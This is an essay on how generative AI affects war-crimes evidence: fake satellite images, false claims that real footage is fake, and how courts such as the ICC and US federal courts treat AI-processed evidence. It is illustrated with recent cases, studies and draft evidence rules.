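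Most witness footage has no such record. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* notes that mainly professionals use compliant cameras because they are expensive. Some recent phones also sign their photographs, but a villager in Darfur is unlikely to own one. Social media platforms may strip out the record with the rest of the metadata. People who film soldiers may also have good reason not to want a file that can be traced to their phone.

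The eyeWitness app is a cheaper option that adds a hash, the time and the place to photographs and videos as the user records them. According to Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI*, it was the only tool of its kind proven in criminal trials as of 2024. But a witness has to install it before the attack, and few people expect to need it.

Even a perfect provenance record shows only that a particular device recorded a file. The scene could have been staged, or the camera could have been pointed at a screen playing a fabricated video. Nearly all genuine war footage lacks such a record, so a missing one is not evidence of fakery. If audiences came to expect signed images, officials could more easily dismiss footage from the people least able to sign theirs.

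### Fake satellite images

On 30 July 2026 Google Earth introduced a feature that let users alter the satellite view of any place by typing what they wanted to see. Matt Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one (*Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Within hours other researchers had made fake bomb craters, fires and waves of refugees. A picture published with Brumfiel's *Google adds AI to satellite images* (2026) shows fake fires on Iran's Kharg Island in the Persian Gulf.

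Google replied that every picture from the tool contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that users could check through its Gemini app or image search. Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved this, and that casual viewers would rarely bother to check. On 31 July Google announced that it was temporarily withdrawing the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards. The withdrawal limited the harm from this tool, but people can still use other image generators to alter a screenshot of a satellite picture.

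These fakes weaken geolocation, one of investigators' standard checks. The false silo stood in a real landscape, so the roads and fields around it would match other maps. An investigator could also correctly geolocate the clips that Liang and colleagues made from real first frames, because the street in the background exists. A matching location shows that the place is real, but the explosion still needs separate evidence.

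An analyst can expose a fake satellite picture by getting an image of the same place and date directly from a satellite operator. But in spring 2026 the operator Planet was withholding its images of Iran, so a journalist who wanted to test a picture of a burning port had fewer sources for a comparison image.

Korda also warns that fake satellite images can help people deny real attacks. An army accused of bombing a school could publish a fake image that seems to show tunnels there. The public would see two conflicting images and might conclude that no one can know the truth.

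### Three disputes over images from Iran

Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, anlen and Alimardani (2026) write in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*. An opinion piece on Common Dreams says somebody used AI to enhance distant footage of a person confronting the military. The authorities then tried to dismiss protest footage as edited or artificial. Enhancement software adds detail that the camera did not record, so the charge of manipulation was partly true of the enhanced copy, but it did not show whether the confrontation had happened.

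The piece does not say whether anyone authenticated the original recording. The natural way to settle the dispute would be to compare the two versions and see which details the software added. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect also reports mass killings of protesters, so the evidence of the killings does not depend on this clip. But people who meant to make the footage clearer gave the government a reason to reject it.

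The second dispute began after the strike on the girls' school in Minab on 28 February. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-made. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) reports that later verification confirmed the photograph was authentic, and links to a post by Malachy Browne, a New York Times journalist who specialises in visual investigations. A government that had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication was now publishing genuine evidence that some of its opponents rejected.

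The best documented dispute concerns photographs by Erfan Kouchari, who works for a state-affiliated student news agency. He took them after a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran on 1 March, and The Telegraph and The Guardian published them. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that they were very likely all AI-generated.

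A real forensic heatmap uses colour to show where a picture has unusual features. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who reviewed these heatmaps for anlen and Alimardani, said they did not pick out meaningful flaws. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of media, thought AI had made the heatmaps. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

Two pieces of evidence supported the photographs. Kouchari published the originals, which showed the same three people in the same positions under flatter light, beside his edited versions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the scene seconds later from another position, with different victims in view. Both men worked for the same photo agency, so they were not entirely independent, but a forger would have had to invent two consistent sets of pictures. The evidence persuaded few of the accusers. Kouchari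 wrote that hundreds of proofs would not change their minds, and later deleted the post.

Genuine forensic methods can also give misleading results. On 9 March a group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute challenged the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which resaves a picture at a known quality and looks for areas that change by different amounts, since these may have been edited. But the group had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post. Saving a screenshot adds compression, so the result could not show whether the original photograph had been edited. The group's thread still had more than 600,000 views.

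Small oddities in an image are also unreliable signs of fabrication. Accounts on Bluesky accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man raising money in Gaza, of being AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Ismail spent hours proving that he was real, though misspelled English is common on cheap textiles.

### What a false denial does to an audience

These cases show that people make false accusations of fakery, but not how many viewers believe them. In a controlled test reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

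Participants rated politicians who falsely denied the video as better leaders than those who apologised, at about 4.2 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. They also rated the video itself from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. The average was about 4.7 after the denial and 3.7 after the apology, so a typical viewer who saw the denial was unsure but leaned slightly towards thinking the video was fake.

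However, belief that the video was fake explains only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may come from the apology, which confirmed that the politician had been drunk. An accused commander would rarely choose between denial and apology, so comparing denial with silence is more useful. Grohmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues (2025) that made this comparison. Blaming misinformation helped politicians when the evidence against them was written text. When the evidence was video, a general claim of misinformation had no clear benefit, but there were some signs that accusing opponents of a smear helped.

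Both studies used embarrassing behaviour by politicians, so they don't show how people would respond to a video of a killing that is supported by witnesses and several other recordings. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, before the most convincing generators appeared, so denials may be more believable now.

### The jury and the Yemen video

The TRUE project at Swansea University studies how deepfakes affect trust in user-generated evidence. Its researchers see a greater danger in courts dismissing real footage than in courts accepting fakes. In September 2023, they held a mock trial in London to see how ordinary people assess user-generated footage. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors’ trust* describes the case, in which prosecutors accused a fictional Saudi pilot of deliberately attacking civilians in Sana'a, Yemen, by bombing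 the same place twice so that the second strike hit rescuers. A former judge of the International Criminal Court presided.

The main evidence was a real video from Twitter that seemed to show the second strike. An analyst from Bellingcat, which had verified the video, testified as an expert. The defence argued that jurors could not rely on the video because nobody knew who had filmed it and that person could not testify. The researchers filmed the trial, showed it to mock jurors and analysed their deliberations.

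*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, reports that the juries generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. Jurors mostly discussed whether the evidence was enough to prove guilt, and deepfakes were not a central concern. Some jurors were uneasy that the person who filmed the clip was not there to testify. The summary doesn't include the number of jurors or a breakdown of their views.

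This is good evidence that jurors in 2023 did not worry much about deepfakes unprompted. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a deepfake allegation, because the defence's reported argument was about the unknown source. If the defence had shown the jury a false heatmap and called its own expert, the deliberations might have gone differently.

TRUE's psychologists also ran an experiment in which some participants received feedback on how well they had spotted deepfakes. The feedback did not make them more accurate or better at judging their own accuracy, but it did make them more likely to suspect that later videos were fake. Jenkins and colleagues give no sample or effect sizes in their summary, but the result points to a risk with media literacy courses. A course that makes people equally suspicious of everything would protect them from some fakes but also lead them to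 doubt genuine evidence.

### Online denial and the courtroom

WITNESS's researchers and TRUE's seem to reach different conclusions, partly because they study different places. Alimardani and Rigot borrow shirin anlen's term "ambient uncertainty" for a general doubt that lets every party dismiss whatever harms it, and they argue that this doubt puts lives at risk. During the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing the death toll, and many distrusted Israeli warnings of coming strikes.

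AI was only one cause of that distrust. Both WITNESS articles acknowledge that decades of official lies had already led people to doubt the government. Denying real footage is also much older than generative AI. Nigeria's army campaigned against the Lekki footage in 2020 without mentioning AI video generators. AI gives deniers a ready explanation for any picture, one that doesn't require actors or a film set.

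Courts have so far been less receptive to claims that real evidence is AI-generated. TRUE's review of international and domestic cases, which Just Security published in 2024, found that lawyers challenged user-generated evidence in many ways but rarely suggested that AI had made it. Guy Reffitt's lawyer made this argument at his trial over the attack on the US Capitol, but the jury convicted him.

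A more relevant case came before the European Court of Human Rights. A photograph of a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, helped to place his unit at a site from which Russia had shelled Ukraine in 2014. Russia pointed to a second version without the number on the tank behind him, and suggested that somebody had faked the picture. Tarasov himself had replaced his profile photograph with this edited version. In 2022 the court held that Russia had identified only possible signs of fakery, which fell well short of showing that the photograph was fabricated.

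Jenkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen the liar's dividend in proceedings over mass atrocities. That still seems true in late 2026, since no later case appears to have been reported and the disputes over Iran took place online. The Tarasov case comes close, but Russia alleged ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

But the absence of such cases is only mildly reassuring. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) note in *New evidence, new challenges* that few trials at the International Criminal Court have relied heavily on user-generated evidence, so defence lawyers have had few chances to dismiss real footage as fake. Trials also take years to begin, and the cases now in court mostly concern events from before the current AI generators. Prosecutors may drop a disputed clip before trial, so a review of case law would miss it. Online denial can also do harm long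 before any trial, by making governments less willing to act or investigators less likely to open a case.

### One clip or many

How much value a genuine clip loses depends on what other evidence supports it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a reported strike on a market happened. If it did, there is an 80% chance that a clip like the one she finds would appear. When convincing fakes were hard to make, the chance of such a clip appearing without a strike might have been 1%, so finding one would have raised her confidence to about 99%. If AI has raised that 1% to 20%, the clip raises her confidence only to 80%.

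Three such clips from unconnected people would bring it back to about 98%, nearly what a single clip used to provide. As with satellite images, this works only if the sources are independent, because one forger could make three clips as easily as one. Investigators therefore gain most from evidence that a video generator cannot supply, such as shell fragments, hospital records, images bought from a satellite operator, or a witness whom lawyers can question.

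Age also protects archives. If Mnemonic can prove that it recorded a file's hash in 2016, a defendant cannot plausibly claim that a generator from 2026 made the video. Hashes are weaker evidence that new footage is real, which is one reason to archive clips on the day they appear, before anyone has time to produce altered versions.

The mock jurors seem to have reasoned similarly. In *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, McDermott Rees and Hausknecht (2026) found that both the jurors and the international judges they interviewed stressed the need for corroboration. This puts people with only one recording at the greatest disadvantage, such as the survivors of a raid on a remote village with a single working phone.

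### Putting a number on the damage

TRUE could measure the effect of a deepfake allegation by repeating its trial with four versions of the defence. The defence would leave the video unchallenged, say that its source was unknown, call it a deepfake without evidence, or call it a deepfake and present a false heatmap. Half of the participants in each version would see only the video, and half would also see a satellite image and a second clip from another witness. Detecting a fall in belief from 80% to 70% would take about 290 people in each of the eight groups, or roughly 2,300 in all. Using real juries would require more people, because jurors influence one another.

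Some participants should see a fabricated video instead. Doubting false evidence is useful, so a fall in belief matters only if it is as large for genuine videos as for fake ones. If an allegation lowered belief in the genuine video by ten points when the video stood alone, but by one or two when other evidence supported it, that would confirm that corroboration protects against the tactic.

Court records could show how often lawyers claim that real images are AI-generated. TRUE's case database would need to record every challenge to a photograph or video, the court's response, and the number of trials in which such evidence appeared. The number of trials matters because even if the tactic appeared in none of 30 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Confidential interviews with prosecutors could reveal how many clips they left out because they feared someone would allege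 the clips were AI-generated.

Researchers could take a random sample of verified pictures posted online from the war in Iran, count how many were called fake, and do the same for Syria in 2015, when the usual accusation was that the scene was staged. If the rates were similar, AI would mostly have changed the wording of denials. A much higher rate in Iran would support WITNESS's view, although the researchers would have to allow for the growth of social media and Iranians' particular distrust of their government. They would also need polls to show whether people believed the accusations, because a post with five million views may have convinced very few viewers.

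## What courts require of evidence processed by machines

Courts have no single test for software. Their requirements depend on what a party uses the output for, so a detector that no one questions in one trial could need days of expert testimony in another.

### Lead, aid or proof

Suppose a detector flags a clip that seems to show a cluster bomb hitting a market. An investigator works out the location and finds the man who filmed the clip, and he testifies. The detector provided only a lead, so the judges never see its score and don't have to decide whether the software is reliable.

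Using software only to find leads can still cause disclosure problems later. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and must disclose evidence that may help the accused. In the earlier search example, the software flagged 1,178 clips and nobody watched the other 98,822. Defence lawyers can reasonably ask what cutoff produced that split and whether anyone searched the rest for clips that might help their client.

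An illustrative aid shows what a witness describes. At the ICC's trial of Ahmad al-Mahdi, who helped destroy mausoleums in Timbuktu in 2012, prosecutors used an interactive display that linked satellite images, photographs and videos of each site. US federal courts have had a separate rule for such aids, Rule 107, since December 2024. It lets a judge allow an aid unless the risk of misleading the jury, or a similar danger, substantially outweighs its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors normally cannot take it into their deliberations. The standard is low because jurors are supposed to rely on the testimony rather than the aid, but an animation can add details that the witness never gave.

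Software output is used as proof when a party asks the court to believe something because the software calculated it, such as that a face belongs to the accused. Someone then has to show how the method works and how often it is wrong in similar cases. A party can use software as proof without saying so. A damage map is an aid when an analyst displays it to explain which streets she examined, but it becomes proof if she has no other basis for saying that a particular house was destroyed.

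### Admission at the International Criminal Court

Under Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the ICC, judges may rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence. They consider its probative value, meaning how much it helps to settle a disputed fact, and any prejudice it may cause to a fair trial. The Statute bars no type of evidence as such, so judges can in principle admit a classifier's score just as they can admit a letter. A face match would be relevant if the accused's identity were in dispute. Its probative value would depend on the software's error rate, and it could be prejudicial if the defence could not test it.

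*New evidence, new challenges* explains that, in practice, ICC judges let the parties submit evidence and apply these criteria only at the end of the trial. Prosecutors who rely on a damage map may wait years to learn that the judges gave it no weight. Meanwhile, the defence has to prepare against every item, and other courts get little guidance until the judgment comes out.

The standard of proof also rises as a case proceeds. Judges issue an arrest warrant on "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed a crime, send the case to trial on "substantial grounds to believe" it, and can convict only if the evidence as a whole proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A video from an unknown source might be enough for a warrant but far from enough for a conviction. Lecorps, Naili and colleagues (2026), in *How is Digital Evidence Used in the International Criminal Court?*, modelled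 this and predicted that prosecutors would use more of both digital and traditional evidence at trial than before it, and the ICC's case record matched the prediction.

### What twelve judges said

Yvonne McDermott and two colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 sitting and one recently retired, for *New evidence, new challenges* between October 2022 and March 2025. The sample is large given that the Court normally has 18 judges, but the judges chose whether to take part. They spoke anonymously. Two of the researchers coded every transcript separately and then agreed on the themes.

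Almost all the judges wanted to know who had made a recording, and one called this "the first port of call". They mostly used "bias" to mean the motives of the person filming, whereas scholars usually mean that some crimes are more likely to be filmed than others. One judge did raise the second problem, contrasting Sudan with Ukraine, where nearly everyone has a smartphone, and said that judges should adjust their expectations to each conflict. If the source is unknown, another judge would look at the file's metadata and ask whether the person filming could have been in that place with that view.

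The judges disagreed somewhat about who should prove that a recording is real. One put the burden on the party relying on it. Another thought a technical demonstration for every uncontested video would waste time, and would ask for proof only once there was some doubt. They agreed more about deepfakes. None expected a bare allegation of fakery to succeed, and one said the question was reasonable doubt, not all doubt. Only one of the 12 judges wanted new rules on admissibility.

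One judge foresaw a dispute in which an organisation receives 15,000 videos and passes 1,000 to the prosecutor, and the defence asks to see the others. The prosecutor doesn't have them, and the defence wouldn't have the resources to watch them all. The same problem would arise if a classifier chose the videos instead of the organisation's staff, except that nobody might have watched the rejected ones.

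To prepare for AI, the judges asked for training, proper databases and specialist staff. One said that the ICC would have to become a "high-tech criminal court". After the interviews, the United States complicated this by imposing sanctions on several ICC judges and prosecution staff, and the threat of more led the Court to replace Microsoft's office software. The Court has since paid more attention to AI. In March 2026 it held a joint conference on AI where two of its judges gave the keynote speeches, according to the programme, the European Society of International Law's *Artificial Intelligence and International Criminal Justice* (2026).

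The judges' calm about deepfakes should be treated with some caution. Three of them had not come across the term before, and two of those learned it from the study's consent form. The interviewers reassured one judge that a very convincing fake of the relevant kind would be rather difficult to make. That may have been fair at the time, but in the crisis footage test described earlier, reviewers mistook most of the fakes from the hardest generator to detect for real footage. The interviews also concerned recordings made by people, and contain little about what a judge would do with a classifier's score.

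### What courts have accepted

Judges have long accepted aerial images when other evidence agrees with them. In 2001 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Radislav Krstić over the Srebrenica massacre. American aerial photographs showed disturbed earth at mass graves, and exhumations confirmed that Bosnian Serb forces had dug up bodies and reburied them elsewhere. Another general, Zdravko Tolimir, later objected that nobody had explained how the Americans had made or edited such images. The tribunal still relied on them in its 2012 judgment because witnesses and exhumations supported them.

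In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, the European Court of Human Rights had to consider both whether and when houses burned. It held in 2021 that Russia had no jurisdiction over the active fighting of 8 to 12 August 2008, but was responsible for the burning and looting of Georgian villages after the ceasefire. The evidence included satellite images of burnt houses, which human analysts had interpreted, as well as witness testimony and reports by human rights groups.

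Social media footage has mattered most at the ICC in cases that never tested it. Judges drew on online videos of shootings when they issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli in 2017, but he died before he could appear. Al-Mahdi pleaded guilty, so nobody challenged the videos of the mausoleums. The 2024 judgment against Al Hassan, an official of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, is more informative. His lawyers disputed the authenticity of some videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges accepted them for four reasons:

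- A witness recognised the locations in some of them.
- A geolocation expert independently identified the same likely locations.
- Another expert used the metadata to show when somebody had last modified the files.
- Similar scenes appeared in videos that had been authenticated.

None of the four would have been enough alone. A file's modification date, for instance, doesn't show when somebody filmed the scene.

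The ICC has been stricter about linking online material to a person. In its 2025 judgment in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, the Court held that a message from somebody's Facebook account does not prove that the owner sent it. By the same reasoning, even if software correctly identifies a commander's account, that does not prove he wrote the orders sent from it.

National courts have used similar evidence to convict people. In 2017, Sweden sentenced Haisam Sakhanh to life imprisonment for taking part in the shooting of captured Syrian soldiers, which was filmed. He said he was carrying out a court's sentence, but online videos helped show that the soldiers were killed only about two days after their capture, too soon for a fair trial. In 2018, a military court in Congo convicted two militia leaders of crimes against humanity in a trial where the evidence included photographs taken with the eyeWitness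 app.

Courts have also accepted computer reconstructions as evidence when both sides could test them. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the passengers and crew of flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Experts had simulated the warhead's explosion to work out where the missile came from. The missile's Russian manufacturer produced a rival analysis, which the court rejected after comparing the two. The court also found no reason to accept Russian claims that videos of the missile launcher on the road were doctored.

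No published judgment in an atrocity case appears to rest on a machine learning classifier. The closest case is probably the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's 2020 conviction of Salim Ayyash for his part in the assassination of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister. The case depended on mobile phone records. Analysts showed that the movements and calls of certain phones were coordinated with the attack, and that one of these phones travelled with phones Ayyash was known to use. The analysis covered a large amount of data, but analysts could explain each step and the defence could check the records. A lower court in Ukraine may have relied on machine learning without attracting notice, since the country has tried many Russian soldiers in their absence and its investigators use facial recognition.

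No court appears to have ruled on an allegation that AI fabricated evidence of an atrocity. The disputes over Al Hassan's videos and the MH17 footage concerned ordinary editing or unknown origins. McDermott and colleagues write that in national trials for international crimes, lawyers challenge what footage can show about the accused much more often than its authenticity.

Courts have dealt with both AI-enhanced video and claims of faked footage in ordinary criminal cases. In 2024 a judge in Washington State excluded a phone video of a shooting that the defence had enhanced with AI software, partly because forensic video analysts did not accept the method. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), a Canadian judge accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had altered police camera footage (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*).

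### Proving that a method works

American federal courts have the most explicit test for technical evidence. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Following the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges ask whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

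The bomblet detector described earlier has high published recall and precision, but very few of its test examples came from social media. If prosecutors offered a detection in a blurred Telegram clip as proof, the defence could argue that the error rate for that kind of clip is unknown. Testimony from an analyst who recognised the bomblet's fins herself would be harder to challenge.

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by having a police officer read out the software's output. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of an officer testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, which no evidence rule squarely prevents. He otherwise finds American evidence rules mostly adequate for AI, according to his abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

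Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, revised it after public comment. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, unless other strong evidence, such as convincing validation tests, shows that the system is reliable. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether the training data suit the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show through validation that the system seldom errs.

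Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 stalled in May 2026, when the Committee declined to send the revised draft out for comment and decided to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving towards shelving the AI rules altogether. Some critics had worried that the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the Committee that parties are already offering AI output without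 experts, especially in criminal cases.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Hundreds of British sub-postmasters were convicted on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, and many of them had no way to show where it had gone wrong. Inner Temple's *New Frontiers in Evidence* reports that speakers at a symposium on user-generated evidence considered the presumption due for reform. The presumption would be a particularly bad fit for image classifiers, because they make mistakes even when they are working as designed.

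### A draft rule for deepfakes

The Committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for claims that a recording is a deepfake. A party now needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is, and a witness who was there can usually provide that. Under the draft, a lawyer who alleged fabrication by AI would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item was fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The Committee is holding the draft in reserve because it has found few cases that would need it.

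*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey of federal judges in early 2026 in which only 15 of 931 respondents reported a deepfake challenge, most of them just one. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa also describes a Texas indictment based on fabricated recordings from an informant. The Committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey, and nobody has established whether the recordings were made with AI.

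The first step of 901(c) is meant to stop lawyers from calling every video a deepfake, but it might not protect footage from war zones very well. The Committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a deepfake allegation, including missing metadata, unexplained compression, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. A genuine clip that a witness sent through WhatsApp and a stranger posted on X has all four. If judges treated those facts as sufficient, prosecutors would face the higher standard for much of the footage in an atrocity case. According to the draft note, testimony from someone who was there would not ordinarily meet that standard, so prosecutors would need corroboration of the kind that persuaded the judges in *Al Hassan*.

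Judges and jurors may also overrate their own ability to spot fakes. The Federal Rules leave authenticity to human judgement, and Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that this tacitly assumes people can tell real from synthetic media well enough, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Detection software wouldn't solve the problem, because it performs badly on reposted video. Under either version of the test, the safest evidence of authenticity comes from outside the recording's content.

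### The defence's right to test a model

One reason the Committee gave for caution about AI output is that defence lawyers cannot cross-examine software as they would a witness, and flaws may be buried in the program. *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* argues that digital evidence often requires special software and expertise that international tribunals lack. Misunderstandings about what the evidence proves could also lead to unequal treatment of the parties, and the defence usually has less money than the prosecution.

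Lawyers who want to challenge a classifier's result need its error rates on similar footage to estimate how likely a mistake was. They need a description of the training data, which could reveal, for example, that the software was trained only on daylight footage from Ukraine. They need the exact version and settings, because an update can change the result. They also need the scores the software gave to other candidates, because a face match is less convincing if the accused scored 0.93 and the second-best match in the database scored 0.92.

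In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that the defence in a robbery case was entitled to information about the facial recognition system police had used, including its error rates. Police had used the system to find a suspect, whom witnesses then picked out from photographs. The match was only a lead, but a poor match could have put an innocent man's picture in front of the witnesses. At the Yugoslav tribunal, Tolimir's objection to images used as evidence failed, but the judges there had other evidence to check the images against.

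At the ICC, the defence may inspect material that the prosecutor possesses or controls and that matters to the defence's case. The prosecutor might not possess or control training data held by a private company. The company may also refuse to release the data, and some of it may identify witnesses.

Prosecutors can reasonably reply that a human expert can examine the evidence and adopt the result. If software flags a bomblet in a picture and a munitions specialist recognises it from its shape, the court can rely on her testimony and ignore the software. The defence can question her, and examining how the detector works would add delay without helping anyone decide what the picture shows.

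That works only when the expert could have reached the same conclusion unaided. She couldn't do so for a fall in radar coherence or a match to a blurred face, because she can't see what the software measured. An expert who adopts such a result is vouching for the method, so she needs the error rates as much as the defence does. Even with visible evidence, she may rely on the machine's result, as the radiologists did, unless she records her own opinion first.

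If a company won't release its model, the defence could test it by submitting its own clips under a confidentiality order and comparing the results with answers it already knows. If the software raised no alarms on 300 clips without the weapon, the defence's expert could be about 95% confident that its false positive rate on such clips was below 1%. Access to the training data would be the better way to find out why the software failed.

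### A damage map offered to prove a date

Suppose a commander whose unit entered a town on 7 March is charged with demolishing a house there. The defence says shelling had already destroyed it in February. Prosecutors offer a radar damage map of the kind used in Gaza, made from satellite passes every six days. The map first marks the house as damaged on 13 March, and the prosecutors conclude that it fell between 7 and 13 March.

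The map is an excellent lead because it shows investigators which week's photographs to look for. But the first detection is a poor guide to the date of the damage, because a ruin can stay unmarked for several satellite passes. The Gaza method had found only 45% of the damage after the first week or so. The usual accuracy figures don't measure this delay.

We can estimate the size of the problem by assuming that the software marks 45% of destroyed houses on the first pass and 30% of the remainder on each later pass. Fighting reached the town on 17 February, and we also assume that the house was equally likely to have been destroyed in any of the four six-day periods since then.

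| House fell between | Chance that the map first marks it on 13 March | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 17 and 23 February | 8.1% | 10% |
| 23 February and 1 March | 11.6% | 14% |
| 1 and 7 March | 16.5% | 20% |
| 7 and 13 March | 45% | 55% |

The prosecution's dates are only slightly more likely than not to be right. That estimate doesn't account for the chance that the software marked an intact house as damaged because the one beside it collapsed. An American judge applying Rule 702 should probably exclude the dates, since nobody has published an error rate for dating a single building this way. The ICC would more likely admit the map and decide at the end of the trial how much weight to give it.

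Other evidence could quickly strengthen the case. If a neighbour testifies that the house blew up after the soldiers arrived, and she is ten times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, the 55% probability rises to about 93%. Detailed photographs would strengthen the case further. If a satellite operator can supply an image from 8 March showing the roof intact and one from 12 March showing rubble, an analyst can mark the house on both and explain what changed. The operator's records would authenticate the dates, and the radar map could then be used only as a lead. Withholding such images does practical harm, because the map may then be the only dated evidence left.

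Developers could also measure the error by testing the software on perhaps 200 buildings whose dates of destruction are known from videos or daily photographs. They would report how many it marked on the first satellite pass after destruction, the second and so on, with separate figures for small houses. If it placed 90% of the buildings in the right six-day period, that figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The defence could repeat the calculation for the disputed house, because the radar images are free.
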